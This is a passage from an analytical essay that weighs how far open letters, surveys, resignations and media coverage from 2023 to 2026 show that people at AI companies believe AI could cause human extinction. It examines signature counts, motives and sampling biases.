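Only the May 2023 statement mentions extinction. The pause letter warned about loss of control over civilisation, but also about propaganda and job automation, so someone who feared only propaganda had a reason to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a "real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. It doesn't say how large the risk is or whether the loss of control would be permanent.

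None of the three texts contains a probability, and a signer's support for a drastic remedy doesn't reliably show how likely they think a catastrophe is. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI eradicating humankind would be enough reason not to build it.

The pause letter has the most signatures, but its total is the least informative about researchers because anyone could fill in the form. In the first days, pranksters added other people's names, and LeCun had to announce that he had not signed. The May 2023 statement had far fewer signatures, but they included those of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its total is not a count of AI researchers either, since the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmental writer Bill McKibben also signed.

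### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the letter's first signers what they had meant by signing it. For their paper, *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They received contributions from 37 people, of whom 21 spoke to them and the others filled in an online form.

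Almost nobody had signed the letter in the hope of getting the six-month pause it requested. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the letter's famous signatories could give it public impact. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

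They agreed that AI companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Most were more worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons or the concentration of power than about extinction. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger". Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, came closer to worrying about control. He warned that a system may optimise exactly what its designers specified, with results they can't know beforehand.

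Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge most of the study's limits. It was a paper for a university course, only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and the participants included a professor of psychiatry and several business people. It is therefore weak evidence that a large majority of early signers did not expect an apocalypse. But a few signers like Vardi are enough to show that a signature doesn't imply agreement with the text, let alone with the views of the organisation that wrote it. A writer who cited the pause letter as a list of researchers who feared extinction would misrepresent several of them.

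### What share of the companies' staff signed in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is more useful as evidence of how common a view is, because nearly all its signers came from a few companies whose size is roughly known. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared. That copy has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere.

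Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to an organisation chart published by the news site The Information (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*). If that was still right in July, 18 percent of the staff signed on or before the first day. But TipRanks, a financial data site, lists 5,051 employees for late June, which would make the share 11 percent. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*), of whom 7 percent signed. That share may be a little too high, because OpenAI already had about 4,500 people in March and planned to grow to about 8,000 (Fortune, 2026). The same calculation would be meaningless for Google and Meta because they employ so many people outside AI.

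These are shares of all employees, and the signers include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The share among researchers could be much higher. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1,500 of Anthropic's 3,000 employees did technical work and 450 of its 533 signers were among them, 30 percent of the technical staff would have signed. Many signers gave only their employer's name, so nobody can work out the real figure from the list.

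The number of signatures kept growing, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, saw "such strong consensus" in the letter. The letter shows agreement between people at rival companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but not a consensus within any of those companies, where most employees had not signed.

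At least five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed. They are not typical of the field, but they are neither outsiders nor pure theorists.

Seventy of the first signers left public comments, which vary as much as the motives in Struckman and Kupiec's interviews. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at an advocacy group, had talked to many signers and told Nolan that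 "they don't want a pause".

The modest request probably helped to attract signatures, and it also made signing safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world may one day need to slow AI development. Employees who signed were therefore not defying their bosses, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong conviction than if signing had risked their jobs.

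### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon was among those who signed in July. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives expressed fear in private but chose their words carefully in the press.

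Coxon's criticism of the companies was narrower than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call their safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and he thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

Several researchers then supported him or gave their own estimates. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two senior Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine "AI experts", including Coxon, and reported an interview with Hinton. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) added Paul Christiano. Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former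 employees of AI companies. Reuters covered the videos in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

| Person | Position | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former pretraining researcher, Anthropic | AI builders believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | The next ten years |
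| Samuel Marks | Head of scalable oversight, Anthropic | AI developers believe extinction or something similarly bad could happen | Possibly the next few years |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Doesn't know the odds of literal extinction, but humanity needs luck | None given |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | The very near term |
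| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award winner | 10% is a reasonable estimate for extinction | None reported |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction | None reported |

Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", but his estimate covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon was writing about the next three or four years. This difference matters because someone who thinks there is a 12 percent chance of extinction by 2036 might put the chance by 2030 at 2 percent. None of the people in the table gave a probability for Coxon's deadline.

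Zeteo's list has the same fault as Alexander's, since its compilers included only people who had warned about AI. Its headline says that nine experts are warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". But Wolfe, one of the nine, wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction and was worried about "a number of ways AI could go poorly", which is a less specific fear than the one in the headline.

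### Testing Coxon's claim about his colleagues

Coxon made a claim about how common a view is. "The people building AI" normally suggests most of them, though it could mean only many of those he knew. "Could" is also vague, since it fits both a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance.

Good evidence supports the weakest reading, that many people at these companies think AI might cause human extinction. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda said so publicly. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed a text about a real risk of losing control, although it didn't mention extinction or a deadline. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also supports this reading, since respondents in industry gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment.

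There is little evidence for or against the strongest reading, that most employees see a substantial chance of everyone dying by 2030. When Grace and colleagues limited the question to the next 100 years, the median was also 5 percent, and nobody can consistently give a higher figure for the next seven years than for the next hundred. But most of those respondents did not work at the leading laboratories, and they answered before the advances of 2026. Lab staff may well be more worried now.

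Other insiders described their colleagues' views. Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

Hubinger, Marks and Turner may not have talked to a cross-section of the staff, since all three worked on making AI safe and people mostly hear the opinions of those they work with. Lab employees could misjudge their colleagues' views as badly as the computational linguists did. Coxon is a useful exception because he helped to build the models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, is another, but his comment on the July letter, that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society", was much milder.

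A short anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at each laboratory could settle the question. Staff would have to estimate the probability of a specified outcome by a fixed date, and the companies would have to let them answer without consequences.

Other people soon repeated the claim in different forms. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, spoke of "the very people building this technology" (Fortune, 2026). The headline of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes Coxon's phrase to researchers in the plural. PBS reported only that "some working on AI development" held this belief, which was easier to defend than Coxon's original claim about how common the belief was.

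Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, treated silence as support, writing, "Nobody at Anthropic denied it." Even if true, this would be weak evidence, because an employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain from arguing with a departing colleague in front of a huge audience, and Hopkins wrote the day after the resignation.

### Sincerity and marketing

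Critics have also argued that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. If so, warnings from their employees would be weak evidence of what those employees believe.

This charge does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of humanity surviving. Thomas lost nothing by saying this, whereas Coxon had actually given up his equity. Neither case rules out other motives, such as a wish for attention.

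Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its public share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to disclose even unlikely risks to investors, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic's managers think these outcomes are likely. But a risk disclosure would be an odd place for marketing, since its purpose is to tell buyers what could go wrong.

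### Why some voices carry further

The press reports it when an employee resigns out of fear of AI, but not when an employee who thinks AI is safe stays in the job, even if there are a hundred such people for each one who resigns. People who think AI is safe also have no reason to resign in protest. There would therefore be a stream of alarming resignations in the news whether worry was common or rare.

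Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this warning spread when many earlier ones had not. It probably spread partly because a senior colleague still at Anthropic confirmed it within hours.

The view counts in Zeteo's article also suggest that blunt statements reach more people. Hubinger's post saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" had 40.2 million views. Wolfe replied that he didn't know the odds, and his post had 506,000 views, about one-eightieth as many. Hubinger was more senior, worked at the company Coxon had left and posted three hours earlier, so his wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, people following the story on X were far more likely to see Hubinger's confident answer than Wolfe's uncertain one.

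Journalists' choice of sources also matters. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, of Oxford University, studied how six British news outlets covered AI. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and did not count worried and unworried researchers separately, but it suggests that academic sceptics are at a disadvantage against industry sources, whatever the company's position on AI risk.

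In 2023 Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that warnings about existential risk were getting outsized attention. The coverage was far out of proportion to the 3.4 percent of UCL respondents who named existential risk as their main worry, but it looks less excessive compared with the 38 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Journalists also have good reason to cover a possible catastrophe more than the share of researchers who expect it would justify, provided they don't imply that most experts expect it.

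Researchers who disagreed have also made their views public, though not always in the same articles. LeCun attacked the pause letter in 2023. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it misleading. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, whose authors objected that the letter ignored harms already happening. *Scientific American* gave critics of the AI Impacts survey plenty of space. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

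Axios's article quotes three worried Anthropic researchers by name and at length, but it gives the charge of hype one sentence, attributes it to unnamed "critics", and answers it immediately. Its writers concede that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

### Reasons to keep quiet

News coverage can exaggerate how common worry is among researchers, but pressure on employees can also hide some of it. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and he later told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job. A count of signatures in April 2023 would therefore have left out one of the most worried people in the field.

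Money can also discourage researchers from speaking publicly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter the following month alleging that companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. In the Palisade videos, employees said that laboratories celebrated those who built new models more than those who urged caution.

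The July 2026 letter gives a rough measure of this reluctance. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24 percent) withheld their names, even though the letter's request was mild and several of their bosses had signed. Some may just have disliked publicity, but for the same reasons, others probably did not sign at all.

The evidence of stigma is weaker. Russell remarked in 2015 that senior colleagues worried privately, and Coxon claims that executives tone down their language "to sound sensible". Both reports suggest that people feared for their reputations, but both are second-hand. If there was a stigma, it had probably faded at the leading laboratories by 2026, when chief scientists were signing letters about losing control of AI. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated may now hesitate to say so at a company whose founders warn of catastrophe.
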